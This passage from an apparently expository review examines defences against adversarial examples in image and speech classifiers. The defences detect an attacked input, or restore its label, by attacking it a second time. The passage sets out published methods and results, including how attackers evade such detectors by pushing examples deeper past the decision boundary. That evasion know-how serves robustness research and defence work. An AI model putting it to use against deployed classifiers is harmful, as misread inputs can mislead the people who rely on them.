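| ℓ2 | 91.25% | 99.13% | 99.17% | 95.82% | 96.04% | 96.75% |
| ℓ∞ | 89.23% | 96.81% | 96.29% | 96.31% | 94.55% | 95.61% |

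Detection thus works well beyond the ℓ2 case that the theorem covers. ℓ0 attacks were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, but this pattern did not appear on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the fact that nothing makes an ℓ0 attack stop right at the boundary. In these figures, re-attacks that minimise ℓ0 separate the images best. Rottmann and colleagues still favour ℓ2, partly because it takes the least computation.

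In practice, a detector needs a threshold for the length of the re-attack. With ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, flagging every image whose re-attack was shorter than 0.0089 caught 4,817 of the 5,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 208 of the 5,000 clean ones. With ℓ∞ attacks, a threshold chosen the same way caught 984 of 1,000 attacked images but wrongly flagged 163 of 1,000 clean ones.

All these results concern attacks that stop as soon as the label is wrong. Rottmann and colleagues left attacks with a higher confidence parameter to future work and don't claim that their detector is impossible to bypass. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which also uses re-attacks for detection, adds a separate detector for adversarial examples with large perturbations.

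## The case that closeness is the attacker's choice

Rottmann and colleagues proved that an attack ends at the decision boundary if it minimises its perturbation and runs for long enough. But an attacker need not use such an attack. On the opposing view, the attacker determines how far past the boundary an example lies by choosing the attack's objective and when it stops. If so, a defence that relies on examples lying close to the boundary works only against attackers who had no reason to go further.

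This view is a stronger objection to correction by a second perturbation if attackers can go further past the boundary without making the change much more noticeable, and they often seem able to. The smallest perturbations found for ordinary ImageNet networks could be ten times longer and, if spread evenly over the image, still change each pixel value by less than one grey level.

### Access to the model does not fix the depth

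Morimoto and colleagues argue that white-box adversarial examples lie near the boundary because the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, but their own measurements point to a different cause. When they re-attacked CIFAR-10 examples with BIM, the shortest and longest re-attacks were both on examples from black-box attacks, averaging 0.0001 for HopSkipJump and 0.0305 for LocalSearch. The five white-box attacks fell in between, from 0.0005 for Carlini–Wagner to 0.0064 for JSMA.

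HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels, yet it depends on the boundary more than most white-box attacks do. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the gradient from these labels. The attack makes many small random changes to the current image and records which of them produce a wrong label. It then averages the changes, reversing the sign of those that produce the right label. At the boundary, this average points roughly along the gradient. Deep inside a region, no small change alters the label, so the attack cannot estimate a direction.

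Each round therefore ends with a binary search between the current image and the clean one, which brings the attack back to the boundary. Suppose the search in the linear example starts from a wrongly labelled point 7 away from the clean input in the best direction. Ten halvings narrow the interval to 0.007, less than a tenth of the 0.08 by which DeepFool overshot.

LocalSearch has no such mechanism, and Morimoto and colleagues attribute its lower success rates to this. But it stops as soon as the label changes, so only its last step can carry the example past the boundary.

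PGD is a white-box attack that, unlike DeepFool, isn't designed to stay near the boundary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes its standard form, which takes a fixed number of steps to raise the loss, even after the label has changed. In the linear example, with an ℓ2 budget of 6, PGD ends at a depth of 2, compared with 0.08 for DeepFool.

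An attacker needs no special skill to push an example well past the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues regard the fixed-budget problem as easier than the minimum-norm problem, because its constraint is a simple limit on perturbation size and PGD solves it quickly and reliably. They found the minimum-norm attacks of 2019 either too weak or too slow.

### The confidence parameter

An attacker can also choose a depth and still keep the perturbation as small as that depth allows. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this, the confidence parameter κ. With κ included, the loss is

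max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ).

At κ = 0, this is the loss described earlier, which stops decreasing once the target class's score ties the highest other score. With a larger κ, the loss keeps decreasing until the target class leads by κ. After that, only the size of the perturbation matters, so the attack ends at an image where the lead is exactly κ. The attack still looks for the smallest perturbation, but one that meets a stricter condition. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the results low-confidence examples when κ is 0 and high-confidence examples when κ is large.

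In the linear example, the correct class leads by 20 − 5s after a move of length s, so a lead of κ for the wrong class requires

s = 4 + κ/5.

Setting κ to 5 increases the perturbation's length from 4 to 5 and gives the example a depth of 1. In general, if the clean input has a margin m and the margin's gradient has an ℓ2 length of G everywhere, the perturbation's length is (m + κ)/G and the depth is κ/G. An attacker who wants the adversarial example to be as far from the boundary as the clean input was must set κ = m, which doubles the perturbation's length.

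Evading a detector usually takes much less. If the detector flags every input closer to the boundary than some threshold, the attacker only has to lengthen the perturbation by that threshold. Rottmann and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0089 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the experiments by Morimoto and colleagues, Carlini–Wagner perturbations on that dataset averaged 0.157, so adding 0.0089 would lengthen them by about 6%. This figure is rough because the two groups used different networks and real boundaries curve. The defender can raise the threshold, but then flags more clean images.

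Since κ is a difference between logits, a given value of κ doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in pixel space. If all of a network's logits were ten times as large, κ = 5 would put the example only a tenth as far past the decision boundary.

Attackers may want depth even when there is no detector, because a high-confidence example is more likely to fool a second model that they can't inspect. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two copies of a detector trained on different halves of the data. Low-confidence examples made for one copy fooled the other 84% of the time. High-confidence examples, whose perturbations were 28% larger, did so 98% of the time. Other attacks are designed more directly for depth. OptMargin, for example, requires nearby images to have the wrong label too.

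### Measuring the distance back

*Attack as Defense* provides the most detailed measurements of closeness, which Zhe Zhao and colleagues use as the basis for a detector. Their explanation of why adversarial examples lie near the boundary resembles that of the opposing view. They write that training pushes the boundary away from clean images, whereas attackers pursue small perturbations, a particular label or few queries, and neglect how firmly the wrong label holds. They expect the pattern to last because these aims often conflict with moving an example farther past the boundary.

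They estimated distances to the boundary with CLEVER, a method that samples the gradient around an image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change the label. They applied it to the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to adversarial examples made from them. The table also shows their detector's AUROC for separating each kind of adversarial example from clean images when it used BIM for the re-attack.

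| Images | MNIST: estimated distance | MNIST: AUROC | CIFAR-10: estimated distance | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | | 0.385 | |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 99.2% | 0.274 | 71.2% |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 99.2% | 0.013 | 95.5% |
| BIM | 0.026 | 99.96% | 0.033 | 86.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 100% | 0.0005 | 99.8% |

All four attacks had full access to the network, but on CIFAR-10 the distance to the boundary after FGSM was more than 500 times the distance after Carlini–Wagner. This strongly supports the view that an attack's objective determines how far from the boundary its examples land. The detector worked better on attacks whose examples lay closer to the boundary, and it did little better than guessing on some of the FGSM examples. The confidence intervals for clean and FGSM images on CIFAR-10 overlap widely (0.385 ± 0.185 and 0.274 ± 0.163), so those two groups may not differ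 in distance.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor FGSM result partly to the network, which classified only 80.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and so had many clean images near its boundary. With another network and other attack settings, the figure rose to 89.9% for FGSM and fell to 91.8% for Carlini–Wagner. An attack's name alone is therefore not enough to predict how easy its examples are to detect.

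Some of the absolute distances may be too large. Zhang and colleagues warn that CLEVER can overestimate a distance when a network's gradients are misleading, and the MNIST figure for clean images looks like such a case. In a later experiment on the same 100 images, Carlini–Wagner changed the label with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.71, and the boundary can't be farther away than a perturbation that crosses it. The two experiments may have used different networks, though. An error of this size is small compared with the gap between clean images and Carlini–Wagner examples, which is a factor of 770 on CIFAR-10.

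Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance to particular classes. Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 were extremely close to one boundary and only moderately close to the others. They were 0.0005 from the class the network ranked second, which was often the original class, but 0.0925 from the class it ranked fifth.

### Detection by counting steps

CLEVER is too slow for a working detector. On the graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used, one estimate took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Their detector instead attacks the input and counts the iterations until the label changes. An input close to the boundary needs few iterations. They count iterations rather than measure time because running time varies between machines.

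The re-attack has to be iterative, which rules out FGSM. Carlini–Wagner and LocalSearch gave unstable results, in Carlini–Wagner's case because its binary search can stall. BIM and its ℓ2 version both worked, as did JSMA and a black-box attack that uses only labels. The black-box attack was usually the least accurate, but it lets someone run the detector without seeing the model.

Zhao and colleagues turn the count into a decision in two ways. One detector compares it with the counts for 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, and takes a majority vote among the 100 nearest. The other needs only clean images. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their counts, and flags an input if

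(count − μ) / σ < −1.28.

If the counts follow a bell curve, this flags 10% of clean images. Suppose clean images take 60 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then 34.4, so an input whose label changes after 14 iterations counts as adversarial, and one whose label lasts for 40 counts as clean.

With BIM as the re-attack, the majority-vote detector's accuracy averaged 98.1% on MNIST, 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on ImageNet. Combining all four re-attacks raised it to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.

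This method also flags some clean images. To compare it with an earlier detector on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues matched that detector's 74% accuracy on clean images, so up to 26% of clean images triggered a false alarm. At that setting, detection with BIM caught 93% of adversarial images. On ImageNet, adversarial images took one query on average to change label and clean images took four, with the threshold set at two. The detector caught 95.2% of the adversarial images and passed 89.6% of the clean ones, but it would also have passed an adversarial image that kept its label for a few more steps.

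These results assume an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What extra depth costs

To find out what an informed attacker would have to pay, they ran Carlini–Wagner on the same images with κ between 0 and 8.

| κ | MNIST: estimated distance | MNIST: iterations | MNIST: ℓ2 size | CIFAR-10: estimated distance | CIFAR-10: iterations | CIFAR-10: ℓ2 size |
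|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 1 | 1.71 | about 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 10 | 1.91 | 0.07 | 9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 20 | 2.11 | 0.08 | 17 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 31 | 2.32 | 0.09 | 24 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 43 | 2.53 | 0.13 | 34 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, raising κ to 8 made the perturbation 2.4 times as large and increased the number of iterations from 1.4 to 34. If spread evenly over the image, the perturbation would change each value by 4.6 grey levels, up from 1.9. On MNIST, this figure rose from 16 levels to 23.

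The perturbation sizes mostly follow the linear formula. On MNIST, each increase of 2 in κ lengthened the perturbation by 0.20 or 0.21. On CIFAR-10, the same increase lengthened it by 0.11 at first and by 0.17 at the end, as the image moved farther from the boundary.

But the estimated distance back to the boundary grew much less than the perturbation did. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation grew by 0.58 and the estimated distance by only 0.13. Another part of the boundary may be closer than the part the attack crossed, or CLEVER's estimates may be inaccurate. By those estimates, examples with κ = 8 were still only a third as far from the boundary as the average clean image, and moving further from the boundary takes a larger perturbation than the linear formula suggests. However, the detector counts iterations, and those increased about 25-fold.

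Zhao and colleagues conclude that high-confidence examples could bypass their detector, but they argue that the larger perturbation exposes the attack in other ways. A person may see it, a detector designed for large perturbations may catch it, or adversarial training may make it larger still. They tested the last two ideas using Carlini–Wagner attacks with κ from 0 to 20.

On MNIST they paired the step counter with an autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean digits, which flags any input that differs too much from its reconstruction. The step counter alone caught every adversarial example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. The autoencoder alone missed 21% at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20, and together the two caught every adversarial example.

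On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network and allowed perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 1.6. Without the step counter, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0 and 21% at κ = 10, and at κ = 15 and above it found no adversarial examples within the limit. With the step counter, it succeeded on at most 3% at any κ. They write that in the sample images that got past both defences, the outline of a cat is visible on a picture of an aeroplane.

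The two defences complement each other, because the step counter catches shallow examples and deep ones need a larger perturbation than the limit allows. However, the tests cover only one family of attacks, and the attacker responded to the defence only by changing κ. The CIFAR-10 results all come from the adversarially trained network. On an ordinary network the perturbation at κ = 8 was 0.99, well within the limit of 1.6, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the step counter alone would stop such an attack. The high detection rate on MNIST is weak evidence for other data, since Carlini and Wagner found that most defences that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10.

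Zhao and colleagues also considered a more direct attack that adds the iteration count to its objective. They dismissed it as infeasible because the count has no useful gradient, and an attack without gradients would have to run a complete re-attack at each step.

### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew everything about the detector could bypass all ten. They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, and that properties which had seemed intrinsic were by-products of particular attacks.

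None of the ten measures the distance to the boundary, and the first re-attack detectors appeared only a year later. The nearest relatives are two methods that check whether a label survives a disturbance:

- One switches off random parts of the network, runs it repeatedly and flags inputs whose predictions vary. It caught 75% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who took the randomness into account fooled it 98% of the time. The average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and became five times as large on CIFAR-10, where at 1.1 it was still invisible.
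- The other blurs every image before classifying it. This removed 80% of low-confidence examples, and high-confidence examples needed perturbations three times as large to survive. But an attacker who treated the blur as an extra layer of the network needed no larger perturbation than before.

The first method was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. Small depth may well explain why ordinary attacks failed against both methods, but it didn't give either one lasting protection. At most, it forced the attacker to use a larger perturbation.

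Tramèr and colleagues later studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, though nearly all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. Two of these defences detect adversarial examples by checking how stable the predicted label is.

Kevin Roth and colleagues proposed the first of these in 2019. It adds random noise to the input and measures how much the predicted class's lead shrinks. A clean image's lead might fall from 10 to 9, a loss of 1. A minimum-norm example might start with a lead of only 0.1 and fall to −5 as the noise pushes it back across the boundary, a loss of 5.1. A PGD example might start with an abnormally large lead of 40 and fall to 25, a loss of 15. The detector flags both the example near the boundary and the overconfident one because each loses much more than the clean image.

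The detector's inventors had reported a detection rate of 71.4% for PGD-style attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of a clean image from another class. These always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them, and its more elaborate version caught 10%. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detector caught none. They argued that the defence relied on the common misconception that the oddities of standard attacks can reveal every adversarial example.

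The second detector counts the steps of a re-attack, as *Attack as Defense* does, but interprets the count the opposite way. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, start from the fact that clean images have adversarial examples close by, though random noise seldom produces them. They reject an input if noise changes its class probabilities too much or if the re-attack needs too many steps. They argue that an attacker must move deeper into the wrong class to pass the noise test, which raises the step count above that of clean images.

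On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues found that the step count alone couldn't distinguish ordinary adversarial images from clean ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues separated them well. The attacks had different objectives. Yu and colleagues optimized their adversarial images to produce the clean image's probabilities with the correct and target classes swapped, and therefore the same confidence, which can explain why the step counts were similar. They also aimed their re-attack at a random class, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly let theirs cross whichever boundary it reached first.

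Yu and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who knew how it worked. In the worst case, it caught 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet while wrongly rejecting 20% of clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues then found adversarial examples that withstand noise and still lie within a few steps of the boundary. Under the same limits on the perturbation, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of their examples.

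They also found that this detector's step count was a poor measure of distance, because its re-attack used the raw gradient of the cross-entropy, which can be as large as 1 near a tie and 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident. They suspect that the detector would have done better with steps of a fixed size. BIM takes such steps, so this particular objection doesn't apply to the BIM version of *Attack as Defense*.

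Tramèr and colleagues evaded a step counter without computing a gradient of the count, which undermines the argument that such a counter is safe because the count has no useful gradient. Their result does not directly test *Attack as Defense*, because that defense rejects low counts and the counter they evaded rejects high ones. Their task was harder in one respect, since they had to keep the count under an upper limit and also pass the noise test. An attacker facing *Attack as Defense* alone only has to exceed a lower limit, and can do so by moving the input farther from the decision boundary.

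Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack can produce images that match clean ones in both confidence and distance from the decision boundary. However, they expect their attack on the noise detector to fail when the classifier is adversarially trained, because earlier work had found it hard to give an image the logits of another class when attacking such classifiers. They ask whether a better attack exists. Zhao and colleagues obtained their figure of at most 3% on an adversarially trained network, using only the Carlini–Wagner attack.

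## Whether a second perturbation restores the original label

A detector that re-attacks an image needs only a quick change of label. Correction also requires the new label to be the original one. Picture three classes along a line, in the order A, C, B. Let t be the position on the line, and suppose the logits are

A: 2 − t, C: 0, B: t − 3.

Suppose the clean image is at t = 0, and class A has the highest logit up to t = 2, C from 2 to 3, and B beyond 3. An untargeted attack stops just past 2, in class C, and a small step back restores A. An attack that targets B must cross all of C and stops at, say, 3.02. The re-attack then moves the image back by slightly more than 0.02, which changes the label to C, and the defender mistakes C for the original label. Returning to A would take a move of more than 1.02, but the defender cannot tell that the re-attack stopped one class too early.

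C's region lies between A's and B's here because B gains on C slowly. B starts 5 behind A and 3 behind C, but it gains on A at a rate of 2 and on C at a rate of 1, so it overtakes A at t = 2.5 and C only at t = 3. If C's logit were −0.5t, B would overtake it at t = 2. C would then never have the highest logit, and A and B would share a boundary at t = 2.5. A has the highest logit at the clean image, so B always starts further behind A than behind any other class. On a short path to B, B will therefore often overtake A last, and the attack will stop at the boundary with A, though this isn't guaranteed.

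### Return rates after untargeted attacks

Morimoto and colleagues measured how often the original label comes back for the same 1,000 adversarial examples per attack and dataset whose re-attack lengths appear above. The network had classified all the clean images correctly. A re-attack with FGSM, BIM or DeepFool counted as a success when the new label matched that of the clean image. With DeepFool as the re-attack, the return rates were:

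| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.3% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| BIM | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 94.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| LocalSearch | 93.9% | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The lowest of the 63 rates was 91.1%, for LocalSearch examples on CIFAR-10. Picking one of the other classes at random would be right one time in nine on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one time in 999 on ImageNet. The choice of re-attack changed the rate by at most 3.4 percentage points, for DeepFool examples on MNIST.

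The re-attack doesn't have to reverse the original perturbation to restore the label. On MNIST, the DeepFool re-attack on HopSkipJump examples pointed almost opposite to the attack, with a cosine of 0.83, and 100% of the examples returned to their original label. On ImageNet the cosine was only 0.01, but 99.7% still returned. Depth past the boundary matters more, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepFool and LocalSearch examples needed the longest re-attacks and had the lowest return rates. On CIFAR-10, LocalSearch examples were the deepest and the least often corrected. The pattern doesn't hold on ImageNet, where FGSM and Carlini–Wagner examples needed re-attacks of nearly the same length (0.0044 and 0.0046), but 92.3% of the FGSM examples returned, compared with 99.3% of the Carlini–Wagner examples.

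The high rates are explained in part by the software. Morimoto and colleagues made their adversarial examples with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, built the library around the smallest successful perturbation, which they consider the most comparable measure of a model's robustness. Its attacks therefore adjust their own settings to find a small perturbation. Foolbox's FGSM, for example, searches for the smallest step that produces a wrong label. The "FGSM" and "BIM" examples in this experiment were therefore probably not made with a fixed budget, which fits the short re-attacks they needed.

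When an untargeted attack raises its strength gradually and stops at the first wrong label, the previous, slightly weaker attempt still had the original label, so the original class is at most one increment away. Return rates above 90% are good evidence about attacks that stop this way, but they provide little evidence about attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget or deliberately go further past the decision boundary.

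Rottmann and colleagues obtained similar rates when both attacks were Carlini–Wagner and ran for 1,000 iterations:

| Norm that both attacks minimised | CIFAR-10: images returned | CIFAR-10: rate | ImageNet: images returned | ImageNet: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 4,994 of 5,000 | 99.88% | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| ℓ2 | 4,997 of 5,000 | 99.94% | 486 of 500 | 97.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 995 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 488 of 500 | 97.6% |

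They also cite a rate of 99.6% from Worzyk and Kramer's earlier MNIST experiments. The theorem of Rottmann and colleagues does not predict these results for more than two classes.

In a separate CIFAR-10 run with 1,024 iterations of the first attack, only five images failed to return to their original class. Two moved to a third class, and three stayed in the class the first attack had put them in. A longer or stronger second attack might have corrected those three, but it could not have helped the two that had already moved to another wrong class.

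### Checking the size of the re-attacks

Morimoto and colleagues describe the re-attack perturbations as extremely small compared with those of the first attack. For the FGSM re-attack, their printed settings don't allow the sizes they report. The shortest possible move changes every pixel value by the listed increment of 0.001, which for a CIFAR-10 image gives an ℓ2 length of

0.001 × √3072 ≈ 0.055.

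The reported averages for CIFAR-10 range from 0.0028 to 0.0352, with 0.0061 for re-attacks on FGSM examples. Pixels already fully black or white can't move any further, which shortens the perturbation a little, but nearly 99% of the values would have to stay unchanged to bring the length down to 0.0061.

The smallest averages correspond to 0.00005 per value, exactly a twentieth of the stated increment. One would expect this if the software found that the first increment already changed the label, then divided that increment into twenty steps and searched again.

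The settings listed for BIM look even less compatible with its results. A single step of 0.05 per value would have an ℓ2 length of 2.8 on CIFAR-10, but some of the reported averages are as low as 0.0001. The library's documentation, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, resolves this discrepancy. It gives the same default values for BIM and describes them only as starting points for a binary search that adjusts the budget and step size together. The search has 20 steps by default, and halving a step size of 0.05 twenty times would reduce it to about 0.00000005.

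The discrepancy affects the comparison between attack and re-attack. On CIFAR-10, the reported FGSM re-attack on Carlini–Wagner examples is 56 times shorter than the attack, but with the stated increment it could be only about three times shorter. On ImageNet, a single stated increment would have a length of 0.39, two and a half times that of the average Carlini–Wagner attack, so the re-attack would be longer than the attack it corrects.

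The FGSM figures support the claim about size only if the search used finer steps than those printed, and anyone who repeats the experiment from the printed settings may get much larger second perturbations. The DeepFool figures are better evidence because DeepFool has no fixed smallest step.

Another of their experiments on CIFAR-10 supports the closeness of the examples without depending on the size of the increments. Morimoto and colleagues limited how much the FGSM re-attack could change any value:

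| Largest change allowed per value | Largest possible ℓ2 length | Return rate, five white-box attacks | HopSkipJump | LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 98.1–100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 99.2–100% | 100% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 55 | 99.2–100% | 100% | 91.1% |

Almost all the white-box examples therefore lay within 0.055 of their original class. LocalSearch examples lay farther away, and about a quarter of them did not return within the tightest limit. Relaxing the limit from 0.01 to 1 made no difference, so the remaining 8.9% probably entered a third class and needed a re-attack in a different direction rather than a longer one.

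### Return rates after targeted attacks

In the A–C–B example, the failure occurs because the attacker targets B specifically. Morimoto and colleagues tested this with first attacks that targeted the classes the network had ranked second to fifth for the clean image. They left DeepFool and LocalSearch out of these attacks and kept the re-attack untargeted. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with DeepFool as the re-attack, along with the average ℓ2 length of the first perturbation.

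| First attack | Return rate, target ranked 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Attack length, target ranked 2nd | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% | 12.2% | 1.06 | 9.18 |
| BIM | 99.4% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 84.7% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 84.5% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| JSMA | 99.5% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 75.8% | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.66 |

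For targeted FGSM, the correction rate fell to 12%, hardly better than the 11% expected from guessing randomly among the nine other classes. The FGSM and BIM re-attacks did no better. For the BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, correction still worked about 85% of the time even when the target was the fifth-ranked class.

Perturbation length alone doesn't explain these differences. JSMA attacks on the fifth-ranked class and FGSM attacks on the second-ranked class had the same average length, 1.06, but 76% of the JSMA examples returned to their original label, compared with 97% of the FGSM examples. The path of the attack seems to matter more. Morimoto and colleagues point out that FGSM moves the image in a straight line, whereas the other attacks can change direction.

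The way Foolbox implements FGSM may make this worse. According to Rauber and colleagues, it computes the gradient once, for the original label, and then looks for the smallest step that meets the attacker's requirement. If Morimoto and colleagues used this version unchanged, their targeted FGSM ignored the target when choosing a direction and moved the image away from class A along a fixed line until the requested label happened to appear. The second-ranked class usually appears early on such a line, but lower-ranked ones may appear only after the line has crossed several other classes. That would explain why the average perturbation length jumps from 1.06 for the second-ranked class to 6.08 for the third. The 12% return rate would then be partly due to a poor targeted attack, but an attacker who wants to defeat correction has no reason to avoid such an attack if the larger change goes unnoticed.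 Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 9.18 changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by 42 grey levels, which is hard to overlook.

ImageNet gave similar results for most attacks. Between the second-ranked and the fifth-ranked target, the return rate fell from 91.5% to 14.4% for FGSM, from 99.8% to 85.3% for BIM and from 98.7% to 81.3% for Carlini–Wagner. Even 14.4% is far better than chance, since there are 999 other classes. HopSkipJump did worse than on CIFAR-10, falling from 81.8% to 56.7%. Its targeted version started from a randomly chosen image of the target class and moved towards the clean image but stopped far from it, with perturbations of length 40 to 53. Many of its examples probably reached a part of the target region that doesn't border the original class.

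When Rottmann and colleagues made the first attack targeted, the return rate for ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 dropped from 99.94% to 73.32%, lower than any Carlini–Wagner rate that Morimoto and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible if Rottmann and colleagues chose their targets at random, because a random target would rank sixth or lower more than half the time. Targeted attacks were also easier to detect, so a defender may reliably notice an attack and still assign the wrong label.

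Even when the second perturbation fails to restore the original label, it removes the label the attacker chose, because the re-attack continues until the label changes. If an attacker has altered a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit sign, the re-attack will stop the car from reading it that way, but the car may still mistake it for something else.

### Other methods and other data

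In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (2022), Kao, Chen and colleagues had already proposed a different way to correct images that a detector has flagged. They use explainable-AI methods to estimate which parts of an image a prediction depends on, and then alter or remove those parts. Morimoto and colleagues compared their re-attack with this method and with several simple image transformations. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each method corrected on CIFAR-10.

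| Method | FGSM | BIM (ℓ2) | BIM (ℓ∞) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 9.3% | 0% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 27.9% | 27.1% | 32.2% | 27.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.5% | 44.6% | 61.7% | 73.1% |
| Kao and colleagues | 58.1% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 93.6% |
| Re-attack with DeepFool | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

On MNIST, the method of Kao and colleagues corrected between 88.9% and 97.2% of adversarial examples, and the DeepFool re-attack corrected at least 99.2%. The comparison is inexact because Morimoto and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the 2022 paper and could not obtain its test images or network weights. They tried to match its conditions, but their adversarial examples would have been easier to correct if they lay closer to the decision boundary than those in the 2022 paper. Still, the gap on CIFAR-10 is large for every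 attack except Carlini–Wagner.

Morimoto and colleagues suggest that FGSM and BIM examples are harder for the explainable-AI method because their perturbations are larger and they may lie farther from the boundary. The size of the perturbations seems the more likely reason. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, BIM and Carlini–Wagner examples were almost equally close to the boundary, but the BIM perturbations were 70% longer. A method that tries to remove the perturbation has to find most of it, whereas a re-attack can leave it in place and just move the image across the nearest boundary.

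Morimoto and colleagues also tested the re-attack on speech, using BC-ResNet-8, a network that recognises ten spoken commands. They used 1,000 recordings, 100 for each command, and kept the re-attack settings from the image experiments. The return rate was 97.9% for FGSM and at least 99.6% for BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA. They left out black-box attacks after LocalSearch succeeded on only 0.3% of recordings.

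These rates are much higher than the two in three that Worzyk and colleagues achieved with speech in 2020, but the first attacks in that study were all targeted. Morimoto and colleagues therefore show that the method extends from images to speech, but only for untargeted attacks, which were also the easiest to correct in images.

### Correction behind a detector

So far, every input has been adversarial. In practice, a detector has to decide which inputs to re-attack, and an example that it misses keeps its wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with the step-counting detector from *Attack as Defense*, in the version that learns its threshold from clean images alone. They followed that paper's set-up, with different classifiers from those in their own main experiments. On CIFAR-10, with BIM for detection and DeepFool for correction, the results were:

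| First attack | Detected | Correct label in the end | Share of detected examples corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2% | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| JSMA | 95.6% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that correction works without degrading the detector's performance. That is fair for three of the four attacks, but for FGSM, more than a fifth of the detected examples received another wrong label. In the main experiment on the same dataset, 99.1% of FGSM examples had returned to their original label.

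Depth is a likely reason for the difference. In the measurements from *Attack as Defense*, FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 lay much deeper than those of the other three attacks. The classifiers also differ, so depth may not be the whole explanation. The detector catches examples that change label quickly, so the FGSM examples it missed were probably deeper still, and the return rate for all FGSM examples in this set-up might be even lower than 78.7%. Among these experiments, the FGSM results give the best indication of how well correction works when an untargeted attack doesn't stop at the boundary.

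Results for FGSM examples were better on ImageNet, where the same combination detected all of them and corrected 95.4%. On MNIST, the detector again caught every FGSM example, but re-attacking with FGSM corrected more of them (97.5%) than re-attacking with DeepFool (89.9%).

### When attacks are rare

A detector also flags some clean images, and the re-attack then turns them into adversarial examples. If the classifier had labelled such an image correctly, the new label must be wrong. The detector in the table above recognised 86.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images as clean, so the combined system mislabelled the other 13.4%.

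How much this matters depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the classifier labels all clean inputs correctly. Among 1,000 inputs, the detector flags

999 × 0.134 ≈ 134

clean ones, so the system re-attacks about 134 clean inputs for each real attack. Without any defence, the classifier would make one mistake in 1,000. With the defence it makes about 134, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to 86.6%. If the figures for CIFAR-10 carried over to road signs, the car would misread more than one in eight untouched signs in order to read the occasional altered one correctly.

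The defence lowers the total number of errors only if attacks are common enough. On average over the four attacks, the system gave 89.0% of adversarial images their correct label. If p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, the corrected labels outnumber the spoiled ones when

0.890 · p > 0.134 · (1 − p),

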